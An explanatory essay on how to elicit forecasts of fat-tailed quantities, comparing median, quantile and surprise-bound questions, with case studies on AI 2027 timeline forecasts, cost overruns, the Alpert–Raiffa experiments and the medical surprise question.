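# Surprise bounds, quantiles and medians: how to ask forecasters about fat-tailed quantities

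## The three ways of asking and the concepts they rest on

Forecast elicitation is the practice of asking people what they believe about something uncertain, in a form that others can use and later check against events. Decision makers rely on it for project costs, equipment reliability, intelligence estimates and the dates of new technologies. When the question is about a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, a full answer would be a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. Few people could write one down on request, so questioners ask for a few numbers instead. They can ask for a single best number, which in careful work means the median. They can ask for the values that go with stated probabilities, such as the value that the outcome has a 95% chance of staying below. Or they can ask how low and how high the outcome would have to be to surprise the forecaster.

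### One forecast, three questions

Suppose a forecaster is estimating how many years a technology will take to reach a set threshold. The forecaster's belief is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. Its median is 10 years and its log standard deviation is 1. Errors in a lognormal distribution are multiplicative, so the technology is as likely to take more than twice the median (20 years) as less than half of it (5 years), with a probability of about 24% each. One standard deviation up multiplies the median by 2.7 and one down divides it by 2.7, so roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 3.7 and 27 years.

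A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability. For this forecaster, each quantile equals 10 × e^z, where z is the matching quantile of the standard bell curve. The 95% quantile has a z of 1.645, which gives about 52 years, and the 99% quantile has a z of 2.326, which gives about 102 years.

| Quantile | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
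| Years | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 10 | 19.6 | 52 | 102 |

This forecaster's median is 10 years, which means they think the outcome is equally likely to come before or after that point. If asked for a "best guess", they might instead give the most likely value, 3.7 years, or the mean, 16.5 years.

Someone who asks for quantiles can request as much of the table as they want. Two matching quantiles are the ends of a central interval. The central interval with probability 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, a general form that *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses for forecasts of when an event will happen. The 90% interval (α = 0.1) therefore runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, which for this forecaster is 1.9 to 52 years.

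Surprise bounds are the low and high values beyond which the forecaster says the outcome would surprise them. The question leaves the forecaster to decide how rare an event must be to count as a surprise, and the answer depends on that choice. If a 1-in-10 chance on the late side is rare enough, the high bound is 36 years. At 1 in 20 it is 52, at 1 in 100 it is 102, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 220. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore seem to disagree by a factor of six. The idea dates back at least to 1969, when Alpert and Raiffa had some of their Harvard Business School students supply "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, according to *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976).

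Requests for quantiles belong to the fixed-probability format, in which the question states a probability and the forecaster supplies the value. The median question is a special case, with the probability set at 50%. The fixed-value format turns this round: the question states a value, a date or a bin, and the forecaster supplies its probability. "What is the chance that it happens within 20 years?" would draw the answer 76% from this forecaster, and the same question about 50 years would draw 95%. With bins, the forecaster would put 24% on less than 5 years, 26% on 5 to 10, 26% on 10 to 20 and 24% on anything later. (A surprise question fixes neither the value nor the probability, which is where its ambiguity comes from.)

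Forecasters probably build much of their probability curve while they answer. If they already had a finished curve in mind, the two formats would be interchangeable, since "52 years at 95%" is the same point whether the question supplies the 52 years or the 95%. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared the two formats in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* and found that asking about fixed values worked slightly but consistently better, so the choice of format has some effect on the answers.

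### Checking the answers against events

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Lichtenstein and colleagues define a person as calibrated if, over the long run, 70% of the propositions to which they assign a probability of 0.7 turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. A single miss is very weak evidence of poor calibration. If the technology in the example arrives after 60 years, it falls outside the forecaster's 90% interval, but the forecaster had allowed a 1-in-20 chance that it would arrive later than the interval's upper end. But if someone assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 of them are true, something is wrong with the assessments.

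The usual check for intervals is the hit rate, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If a calibrated forecaster gives 90% intervals for a hundred different technologies, about 90 outcomes should fall inside, with about five below and five above. The surprise index is the share of outcomes that fall outside the most extreme quantiles a forecaster gave. For someone who gives 1% and 99% quantiles (1 and 102 years in the example), it should be 2%. Despite its name, the index is hard to apply to surprise bounds, because they have no probability attached and so there is no correct share of misses to compare with.

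A good hit rate also doesn't prove knowledge. The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern, who argue in *the case for overconfidence is overstated* that the usual reading of these experiments is too harsh, point out that anyone can reach 90% on ten questions by giving nine intervals from zero to infinity and one absurd one. Researchers who want to reward narrow intervals as well as accurate ones need a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

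Most of the work on this subject is motivated by the finding that people's intervals are much too narrow. In laboratory studies that ask for 90% intervals on questions such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the truth about half the time. Dorst and Mandelkern put the usual hit rate at 40 to 60%, and Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, put it at less than 50%. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20 to 50% of true values lay below people's 1% quantiles or above their 99% quantiles, when only 2% should have. Giving intervals that are too narrow for their stated confidence is called overprecision.

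In the running example, suppose that the dates of many such technologies are spread out as in the table, and that a forecaster gives 5.1 to 19.6 years as a 90% interval. Those are the 25% and 75% quantiles, so the interval will contain the outcome 50% of the time, in line with the laboratory results. The outcome will come later than the upper end one time in four, while the forecaster's interval implies one time in twenty. If an analyst takes the interval at face value and fits a lognormal curve to it, the 99% quantile comes out at 26 years, when the true figure is 102. The analyst would give a delay of more than 26 years a 1-in-100 chance, but the true chance is about 17%.

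It is less clear why people give such narrow intervals. The standard interpretation is that they are surer than they should be. Dorst and Mandelkern think much of the narrowness comes from ordinary habits of answering, in which people trade accuracy for informativeness. A guest who expects to arrive at about half past five, for example, does not say "between 5 and 8". The forecast's tail is too short on either account, but the remedy depends on the cause. A different question might bring out a wider belief if the trouble lies in the answering, but it will not widen beliefs that are themselves too narrow.

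Overprecision is easy to confuse with thinking too highly of oneself, partly because psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for both. Moore and Healy separate three meanings. A student who believes she got five answers right on a ten-question quiz, when she got three, shows overestimation of her own performance. If she believes her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, that is overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty about where the truth lies, on any subject. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes a student who is sure he failed an exam with less than 60% and came last, but who in fact got 75% and an average rank. He underestimated his score and underplaced himself, but was still overprecise.

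These faults also behave differently. Moore and Healy find that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking reduce it, but none of those they review reverses it. So a forecaster can be modest about their abilities, or pessimistic about the pace of their field, and still say "ten years, give or take one". Of the three faults, only overprecision is directly about the width of a forecast.

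### Thin tails and fat tails

The harm done by a too-narrow interval depends on the quantity. Adult height is the standard harmless case. In a population with a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, the 95% quantile is 186 centimetres and the 99% quantile is 193. People taller than the 95% quantile exceed it by about 4 centimetres on average and account for under 6% of the population's total height. In the technology example, the 95% quantile is 52 years and the 99% quantile is twice that. Outcomes beyond 52 years average 86 years and contribute 26% of the mean, despite having only 5% of the probability.

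For forecasting purposes, a distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate averages and losses. Taleb, a former trader who writes on extreme risk, illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is improbable, the most likely combination is 2.05 metres each. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely combination is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. An extreme total comes from several moderately unusual values when tails are thin, and from a single enormous value when they are fat.

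*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) uses a stricter definition, reserving "fat-tailed" for power laws, in which the probability of exceeding a value falls roughly as a fixed power of that value. No lognormal qualifies, because its tail eventually thins out faster than any power. Still, Taleb's book describes the lognormal as thin-tailed at low variance and as behaving like a very thick-tailed distribution at high variance. The running example lies somewhere between, with 69% of outcomes below its mean, compared with 85% in the wider lognormal that Taleb and colleagues plot.

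Costs can be much worse. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared actual with estimated cost for 4,677 computing projects. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical estimate was about right, but the mean was 1.8. The largest ratio came from a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the ratios fit a power law with a finite mean but infinite variance, and on that curve the 99% quantile is about 3.5 times the 95% quantile. The sample leaves out abandoned projects, which would probably have made the overruns look worse.

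Taleb and colleagues report an even heavier tail for deaths in pandemics, so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean. The average never settles as we add more past pandemics, because the next record can exceed the total of all earlier ones.

The evidence on technology dates is thinner than the evidence on costs, but there is good reason to expect a long late tail, because dates depend on the speed of progress. Suppose a forecaster knows how far a technology has to go and expects it to take 10 years, but thinks progress might run at half or double the expected pace. The slow case takes 20 years and the fast case 5, so the technology could arrive ten years late but only five years early. Taleb and colleagues show a similar effect in growth, where a well-behaved error in the growth rate becomes a fat-tailed error in the thing that grows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study by Little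 of 106 software projects at one company. The projects took twice as long as planned on average, and the ratios of actual to planned time followed a lognormal curve. One company's software is a narrow base, and the running example ignores the possibility that a real technology never reaches the threshold.

Errors can also compound within a single analysis, instead of cancelling, if every distribution in it is too narrow. The Rasmussen report of 1974, a study of nuclear power safety, assumed lognormal failure rates at each level of its analysis and specified each distribution by its 5% and 95% limits. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that such limits may be grossly biased and that the errors could compound in this way.

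## What a single median leaves out

The limits in the Rasmussen report were probably too narrow, but its readers could see them. Many forecasts consist of a single number, so readers have no range to check, and it is often unclear what the number represents.

### Which number people give

A forecaster asked for a "best guess" must choose what kind of answer to give, and the sensible choice depends on how errors are penalized. In an office sweepstake on the year a technology arrives, only an exact hit wins, so the best entry is the most likely year, the mode. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, the best answer is the median. If it is proportional to the square of the error, so that a miss of 20 years is penalized four times as heavily as a miss of 10, the best answer is the mean. For the forecaster in the running example, the mode, median and mean are 3.7, 10 and 16.5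 years.

People may also shift their answer because errors in one direction are worse for them. Suppose a forecaster has to promise a date, and the penalty for each year of lateness is three times the penalty for each year of earliness. Moving the promise a month later adds one unit of penalty if the technology arrives before the promised date and removes three units if it arrives after. The move is worthwhile until arrival before the date is three times as likely as arrival after it, which happens at the 75% quantile, or 19.6 years. Someone with the same belief and the opposite incentives would promise the 25% quantile, 5.1 years. An outsider would take this gap of more than fourteen years for a disagreement about technology.

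### Two forecasts with the same median

Asking explicitly for the median removes that ambiguity, but the answer still doesn't show how wide the forecast is. The table compares two lognormal forecasts, each with a median of 10 years. Their log standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 1 in the running example.

| | Narrow forecast (0.5) | Wide forecast (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7.8 | 1.1 |
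| 5% quantile | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 11 | 31 |
| 95% quantile | 23 | 118 |
| 99% quantile | 32 | 328 |

Suppose an electricity company has to keep an old plant running until the new technology arrives, and the plant will last another 25 years. The chance that the plant wears out first is about 3% under the narrow forecast and 27% under the wide one. If the plant could run indefinitely, the expected bill for running it would be nearly three times as high under the wide forecast. The chance that the technology arrives within two years is less than one in a thousand under the narrow forecast and 14% under the wide one.

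Adding up medians can also give a poor estimate of a total. A ministry that budgeted for thousands of equal-sized computing projects like those Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied would be about right on the typical project but would overspend by 80% in total.

### How 2027 became a prediction

Forecasts of advanced AI offer an unusually well-documented case of a single number being misunderstood. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. His co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster, explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team chose a story because it reaches a wide audience and feels more real than an abstract argument.

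When *AI 2027* was published, the year in its title was Kokotajlo's mode, or most likely date, and for other authors an early date that they could not rule out. It had been Kokotajlo's median when drafting began in January 2024, but by then his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the co-author Scott Alexander added that changing the date would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means that about 80% of the possibilities would be slower.

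Much of the press read the 2027 date as a confident prediction. In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed the date back. The group's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists the mistakes. Some articles implied that the authors had been sure of 2027, some compared the old mode with a different kind of figure from the new forecast, and some attributed a default forecast based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* also compared unlike figures. It gave 2027 as the authors' likely date and put the revised date for superintelligence nearer 2034, so a reader would infer a slip of about seven years. But Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top human experts had moved by about two and a half years,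 and Lifland's by about three and a half.

The new figure was the model's output with every input set to its median, which is not the same as the median of the output. If a project has two independent stages, each with a lognormal duration whose median is 5 years and whose log standard deviation is 1, the two medians add up to 10 years. The median of the total is about 12, because a long delay in either stage is enough to make the whole project late. The AI Futures Project notes that the two kinds of figure sometimes differ significantly in its own model. It also concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so journalists had little chance of comparing the same statistic from each forecast.

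Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses Kokotajlo's forecast at the time to argue that no single number would have been enough. Kokotajlo's mode for the arrival of top-expert-level AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Counted from 2026, that is a 10% chance of arrival within 1 year, a median of 4 years and a 10% chance of more than 25 years. A lognormal curve through the median and the 25-year point has a log standard deviation of about 1.4, close to that of the wide forecast in the table.

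Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as roughly three to five years. Academics may mean a named year as a median, he writes, but most people take it as the moment they may "start complaining the predicted event hasn't happened yet". He expected *AI 2027* to get some of these complaints once 2027 came. He also suspects that part of the disagreement about AI dates comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person says the predicted AI could come within a few years, and another says 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

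Readers who replied to Ord mostly accepted the point about belief but worried about how to convey it. One said that a distribution would mean nothing to most of his friends, and that people seemed to find even "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, since American families already deal with test-score ranges in a similar form. Ord's wording seems better for conversation because it needs no statistics and the gap between its two dates makes it harder to mistake for a deadline.

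In the same exchange, a reader called it disingenuous to build the story around 2027, and one of the co-authors replied that using a mode is fine if it lies between roughly the 15% and 85% quantiles and the writers are open about it. Another reader compared the scenario to a work plan. The steps of a job may add up to four months when its owner writes them out, while the owner's best estimate is six, because the estimate allows for delays that no plan can name in advance. This is a good reason for a step-by-step story to reach its outcome earlier than its author's median, but a weaker reason to put the story's date in the title, where people will see it without the explanation.

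Later updates showed that it was also unclear what the medians assumed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the authors' medians for top-expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then disclosed that they had never settled whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their dates from August 2026 onward assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not directly comparable with the older medians.

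In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave chances of between 35% and 65% that top-expert-level AI would arrive before 2028. The main trigger for the update was a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, from which they estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Because they had a distribution, they could see that the estimate lay far out in its tail and that the model needed revising. From a median alone, they could have seen only that progress was faster than expected.

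Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, quotes the range of 35% to 65% correctly but then shortens it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027", although an author at 35% thinks 2027 will probably pass without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people now treat 2027 as the baseline. He rejects plans that assume more time than that, and also plans that fail if the crucial events come later. Someone who has heard only the year could easily make either kind of plan.

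### Do point and yes/no forecasts help when sizes have fat tails?

Ord objects that one number conveys too little of a forecast. Taleb and colleagues argue that for pandemics, wars and other quantities with power-law tails, forecasting a single number makes no sense, and that yes/no forecasts are of little use for managing the risk. They wrote in 2020, after many research groups had issued single-number forecasts of COVID-19.

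Their argument rests on the law of large numbers, which says that the average of a sample settles towards the true mean as the sample grows. How fast it settles depends on the tail exponent α, the power at which the chance of exceeding a value falls as the value rises. If α is 1 or less, as they report for pandemic deaths, there is no finite mean. If it is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the average can approach it extremely slowly. At an α of about 1.13, which corresponds to 20% of people holding 80% of the wealth, an average needs 10^14 observations to become as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. They propose treating anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. Cirillo, one of the three, repeats the rule in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), so that is not independent support. The rule would also cover some fairly ordinary business, since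 the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to the worst computing projects implies an α of about 1.3.

This argument is hard to fault for means, but it doesn't apply to medians. A power law with an α of 0.5 has no finite mean, but its median is four times its minimum value, and the median of 300 observations will typically be off by only about 12%.

Taleb and colleagues object to yes/no forecasts, and their objection applies equally to medians. The survival function of a quantity gives the chance that it exceeds each possible value. A yes/no question ("will it exceed 10 million?") asks for one point on that function, and the median is the point where the function crosses 50%. They agree that forecasters can estimate such points, but object that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 while losses do not. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that a pandemic will kill more than 10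 million people within a decade. Under the first forecaster's power law, with an α of 3, death tolls beyond that threshold average 15 million, while under the second's, with an α of 1.2, they average 60 million. Both forecasters will receive the same score whatever happens, yet an insurer who treated their forecasts as equivalent could go bankrupt. Insurers therefore work with the expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond a threshold.

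Taleb and colleagues also called "superforecasting" a masquerade. The term comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators found and trained unusually accurate forecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the programme was meant to improve intelligence analysts' probabilities on questions that would resolve soon, not to measure tails. The organisers picked events that experts rated between 10% and 90% likely, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. For a question like that, a probability is most of what a decision maker needs.

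They also argue that the two programmes fit together. A forecaster's skill determines how many false alarms a government must accept to catch a given share of real threats, and the government's caution determines how large a share it wants to catch. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves based on tournament results. To catch half of the real events, a government relying on superforecasters would raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, against 31% with ordinary forecasters. To catch 99%, the figures are 90% and 96%. This last comparison supports Taleb's side more than Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, because it shows that better forecasting of this kind removes few of the false alarms when a threat is too dangerous to miss.

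Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is about priorities. Taleb and colleagues want precautions against systemic risks without waiting for evidence of harm, but they grant that some risk claims are frivolous, and they limit the principle to fat-tailed processes that multiply, as contagion does. Tetlock and colleagues point out that someone can also tell a worst-case story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Choosing among these stories requires at least a tacit judgement of how probable each one is. The mathematics of tails can't replace that judgement, because it describes how large an event could be but not whether a particular story is credible. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That yes/no forecast about a fat-tailed event would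 have been worth having even without an estimate of the death toll.

It would also have required skill at low probabilities, which the programme's evidence does not cover. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. As of 2022, nobody had tested where the benefit ends. They also accept that estimating the tail of a quantity such as deaths in a war between the US and China would require forecasts of the whole distribution. The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of extreme events than the word "masquerade" suggests.

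### When a median is enough

Medians remain popular for good reason. They are quick to give, so it is practical to ask for them repeatedly over many years. The AI Futures Project has more past data on medians than on any other statistic, so it can trace Kokotajlo's median for advanced AI from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022 and back out to 2030, but nobody kept a comparable record of his 95% quantiles.

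Medians are also easy to combine. If five people answer 5, 8, 10, 15 and 200 years, the middle answer is 10 and the average is about 48. If the last person types 2,000 by mistake, the average rises to about 408 and the middle answer stays at 10. But the middle answer would also stay at 10 if the fifth person were the only one who understood the obstacles.

Some quantities have a usable median but no usable mean. A forecaster who gives a technology a 20% chance of never arriving has no finite mean arrival date, but can still name a year by which arrival is as likely as not. The median also converts directly from speed to time. If progress runs at a constant but uncertain speed, and the median speed is a tenth of the distance per year, the median time is 10 years. Dividing the distance by the mean speed underestimates the mean time, because slow cases add more years than fast cases remove.

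A median is enough for a decision when a forecast that is too high is about as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. That might be true for a laboratory planning next year's tests with a forecast of an AI benchmark score, a kind of question on which medians have a public record of hits and misses. It is not true for the electricity company with the ageing plant. Medians alone also can't distinguish the narrow forecaster from the wide one. Over many technologies, about half the outcomes should fall above a good median and half below it, and both forecasters would pass that test with the same answers. Their 90% quantiles would distinguish them, since the narrow forecaster's is 19 years and the wide forecaster's is 68.

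## Asking what would surprise the forecaster

A questioner could distinguish wide forecasts from narrow ones by asking each forecaster how late the technology would have to arrive to surprise them. The question contains no percentages, so people who have never heard of quantiles can answer it in years. But to use the answer in a calculation, the questioner has to convert it to a probability, and most of the difficulty is in that conversion.

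### How the format works

"Surprised" is a mild word, so a questioner who cares about the far tail might instead ask for a date that would astonish the forecaster. Risinger (2018), in *Leveraging Surprise*, argues that jurors should judge evidence by how much the opposite conclusion would surprise them, and proposes a scale of words from "mildly surprised" to "shocked". A forecaster could give one date for each word, which would show how quickly their disbelief grows as the date gets later.

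The forecaster then looks for each bound by imagining scenarios. They might start with 20 years, think of a way the technology could take that long (a failed design followed by a funding shortage, say) and ask whether it would surprise them. If not, they try 30 years. They stop at a date they could explain only by something they find hard to believe, then look for the early bound in the same way.

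In two experiments, people who had to explain an outcome rated it as less surprising than people who only answered comprehension questions about it. Two forecasters with the same knowledge may therefore give different bounds because one spent longer thinking of explanations. Since most people's ranges are too narrow, the extra effort will usually improve the bounds.

Searching in only one direction can bias the forecast. *Surprise as a Cue to Probability*, a report from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, describes a test of a related exercise. In the test, 101 people gave probabilities about present-day Americans, such as the chance that a young conservative has a tattoo. One group first imagined meeting such a person and rated how much a tattoo would surprise them. Another group rated their surprise at a tattoo and at the lack of one. Neither exercise made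 people more accurate than a control group. But those who had imagined only one outcome gave it a higher average probability on all 13 questions, and those who had imagined both did not. The questions were about settled facts, so the result may not hold for forecasts, but it is a reason to ask for both bounds.

Forecasters should also look at the past, which people tend to neglect. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Brown in which 31 people forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, with the history of each one in front of them. For 11 of the quantities, the outcome fell between the lowest and highest past values. The participants' ranges, which should have missed 2% of the outcomes, missed 42%.

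The last step is to convert the bound to a probability. The questioner could assume that "surprise" means a 1-in-20 chance on each side, but the forecaster may have meant something else. Asking the forecaster for the chance that the outcome will pass the bound is better, though this turns the exercise into the fixed-value format and the forecaster has to state a percentage after all. If the forecaster has a record of earlier surprise bounds, the questioner can count how often outcomes fell outside them and use that share as the probability, whatever the forecaster meant by "surprise".

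### Four wordings for an extreme

Alpert and Raiffa compared the surprise wording with explicit probabilities in 1969. Their study circulated for years as a rough draft and is now online as Alpert and Raiffa (2013), *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Their students, who knew the basics of decision analysis, gave a median, 25% and 75% quantiles, and then extreme low and high values for each of several uncertain quantities. Four groups received different wordings for the extremes. Lichtenstein and colleagues report how often the true value fell outside these extremes.

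| Wording of the extremes | Ranges given | True value outside | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 700 | 47% | 0%, taken literally |
| Astonishingly low and high values | 700 | 38% | not defined |

The wording made little difference. On a bell curve, the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles lie a third further from the median than the 1% and 99% quantiles, and the limits of the possible should lie even further out. Yet the students who gave the limits of the possible missed slightly more often than those who gave 1% and 99% quantiles. The students seem to have chosen values that felt extreme, whichever wording they received. The astonishment wording did best, but its lead of eight points over the 1% and 99% wording is weak evidence that it works better. The students answered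 only about ten questions, so one quantity that most of them misjudged could account for the gap.

Alpert and Raiffa, discouraged by the number of misses, then tried training. New groups gave 1% and 99% quantiles for ten quantities, received a long report on their results with an appeal to spread out their extremes, and gave quantiles for ten more. Misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in another, which included students from outside the business school. Pickhardt and Wallace later gave one group six rounds of practice with feedback, and its misses fell from 46% to 24%. Training helped, but even the best of these groups missed more than four times as often as it should have.

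For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa discarded the stated extremes and fitted a smooth curve to the three middle values. The curve's extremes missed as often as the stated ones, because the middle values were also too close together. An analyst therefore can't repair a narrow forecast by keeping its centre and adding a standard tail.

One expert did far better with the astonishment wording. In unpublished work that Lichtenstein and colleagues report, Pratt had the expert forecast attendance at 175 films or double bills in two local cinemas over more than a year. Only 5% of the attendances fell outside the expert's astonishingly low and high values. The expert learned every result, though the feedback seemed to help only in the first few days. But the 25% to 75% range held only 37% of the outcomes, and the expert's ranges were no wider for the films whose attendance the expert misjudged most.

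Outcomes that should have astonished Alpert and Raiffa's students happened 38% of the time, compared with 5% for the cinema expert. The students faced unfamiliar quantities, while the expert faced the same kind of quantity every week, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from what they knew and how much from what they took "astonishing" to mean. A questioner who receives only a bound can't separate the two either.

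### What surprise measures

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed replacing probability with surprise in business planning. In his scheme, a planner gives each possible outcome a degree of potential surprise, which ranges from zero if the planner sees no obstacle to the outcome to a maximum if the planner considers it impossible.

Degrees of surprise don't add up the way probabilities do. Several rival outcomes can all have zero surprise, and the surprise of "A or B" is the smaller of the surprises of A and B. Probabilities must add up to 1 across all outcomes, so a planner who thinks of a new possibility must take probability away from the old ones, whereas under Shackle's rules the planner can add it and leave the rest alone. He thought this suited business decisions, because nobody can list every outcome in advance or know how much probability to reserve for the ones they missed.

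A graph of potential surprise against arrival date is typically flat in the middle, where no date would surprise the forecaster, and rises towards very early and very late dates. A surprise bound is the date at which the curve reaches a chosen height on one side. The forecaster might give quite different probabilities to dates in the flat part, and the bound doesn't reflect those differences.

Shackle's idea has had some influence. Spohn's *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* starts an overview of non-probabilistic measures of uncertainty with Shackle's functions and ends with ranking theory, which grades how firmly people believe or disbelieve things. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* argues that Shackle gives scenario planners the theory they have lacked, because they too consider whether an extreme future is plausible without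 assigning it a probability.

The scheme has serious drawbacks for anyone facing a fat tail. An insurer can't calculate an expected loss from degrees of surprise, and nobody can show they were too high or too low by counting outcomes. Risinger objects to numerical probabilities for beliefs about facts because they are falsely precise and vary greatly between people. Surprise bounds also vary between people, but the variation is harder to notice without numbers.

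Psychologists have had trouble relating surprise to probability. Every lottery result is extremely improbable, but hardly any surprise people. Teigen and Keren proposed in 2003 that surprise depends more on the contrast between what happened and what people expected than on low probability. An outcome with a 1% chance is unremarkable if 99 others were just as likely, but startling if a single alternative had a 99% chance.

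If that is right, surprise bounds may be badly placed for quantities with a long tail on one side. Suppose the forecaster in the running example, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, feels contrast as a distance in years and would find a miss of more than 8 years surprising. The bounds are then 2 and 18 years, but the forecaster's own beliefs imply a 5% chance of arrival before 2 years and a 28% chance of arrival after 18. Bounds set by ratios would avoid this, so a questioner could ask how many times longer than expected the wait would have to be to be surprising.

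Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, propose that an observation surprises people when it undermines the model they have been using and points to a different cause. This suggests that surprise bounds depend on what forecasters already know about the tail. Someone who knows that a fifth of such projects run very late can put a 30-year wait down to bad luck, while someone who has never thought about delays would have to rethink their view of the field. The second forecaster will therefore give narrower bounds, even though knowing less about delays is a reason to give wider ones.

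Ginther and Cheng (2018), in *Surprise vs. Probability as a Metric for Proof*, tested Risinger's proposal on 469 Americans. Each participant read one of seven versions of a murder case, ranging from almost certain innocence to almost certain guilt. They then rated, from 0 to 100, the probability of guilt, the probability of innocence, how surprised they would be by guilt, or how surprised they would be by innocence. Surprise at innocence closely tracked the probability of guilt. But in several of the cases with middling to strong evidence, a typical participant asked for the probability of innocence put it at about 50%, while a typical participant asked about surprise at guilt rated it at only about 20.

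The probability ratings seem to be partly at fault. Across the seven cases, the two surprise ratings mirrored each other, as they should, but the two probability ratings did not. Surprise ratings may therefore be at least as coherent as probability ratings, though a surprise rating of 20 does not mean a probability of 20%.

Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs and the numbers on bingo balls. Participants gave a 50% interval for each guess, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated their surprise after learning the answer. When the answer fell outside the interval, those who had felt confident were more surprised than those who had not. People who had given narrow intervals were hardly more surprised than people who had given wide ones. A forecaster's interval is therefore a poor guide to the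 point at which they would be surprised, and that point may be a poor guide to their interval. People may keep giving narrow intervals partly because they feel little extra surprise when they miss.

### The doctors' surprise question

The largest test of surprise as a forecasting tool comes from medicine. To identify patients who need palliative care, doctors ask themselves, "Would I be surprised if this patient died within 12 months?" Doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live, and the question is meant to correct for that by making them consider whether death is possible, even if unlikely. British primary care and the American Heart Association have both adopted the question.

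*The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 cohorts with 68,829 patients. Doctors had answered "not surprised" for 69% of the patients who went on to die (the sensitivity) and "surprised" for 69% of those who survived (the specificity). Of the patients whose death would not have surprised the doctor, 40% died (the positive predictive value), compared with 11% of those whose death would have been a surprise.

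Results varied greatly between studies. Doctors anticipated 94% of the deaths that came within three days among cancer inpatients in east Asia, but only 2 of the 16 deaths that came within 30 days among respiratory inpatients in the United States. Gupta and colleagues found that the question worked best over short periods, with experienced respondents, and in groups of patients with a high death rate.

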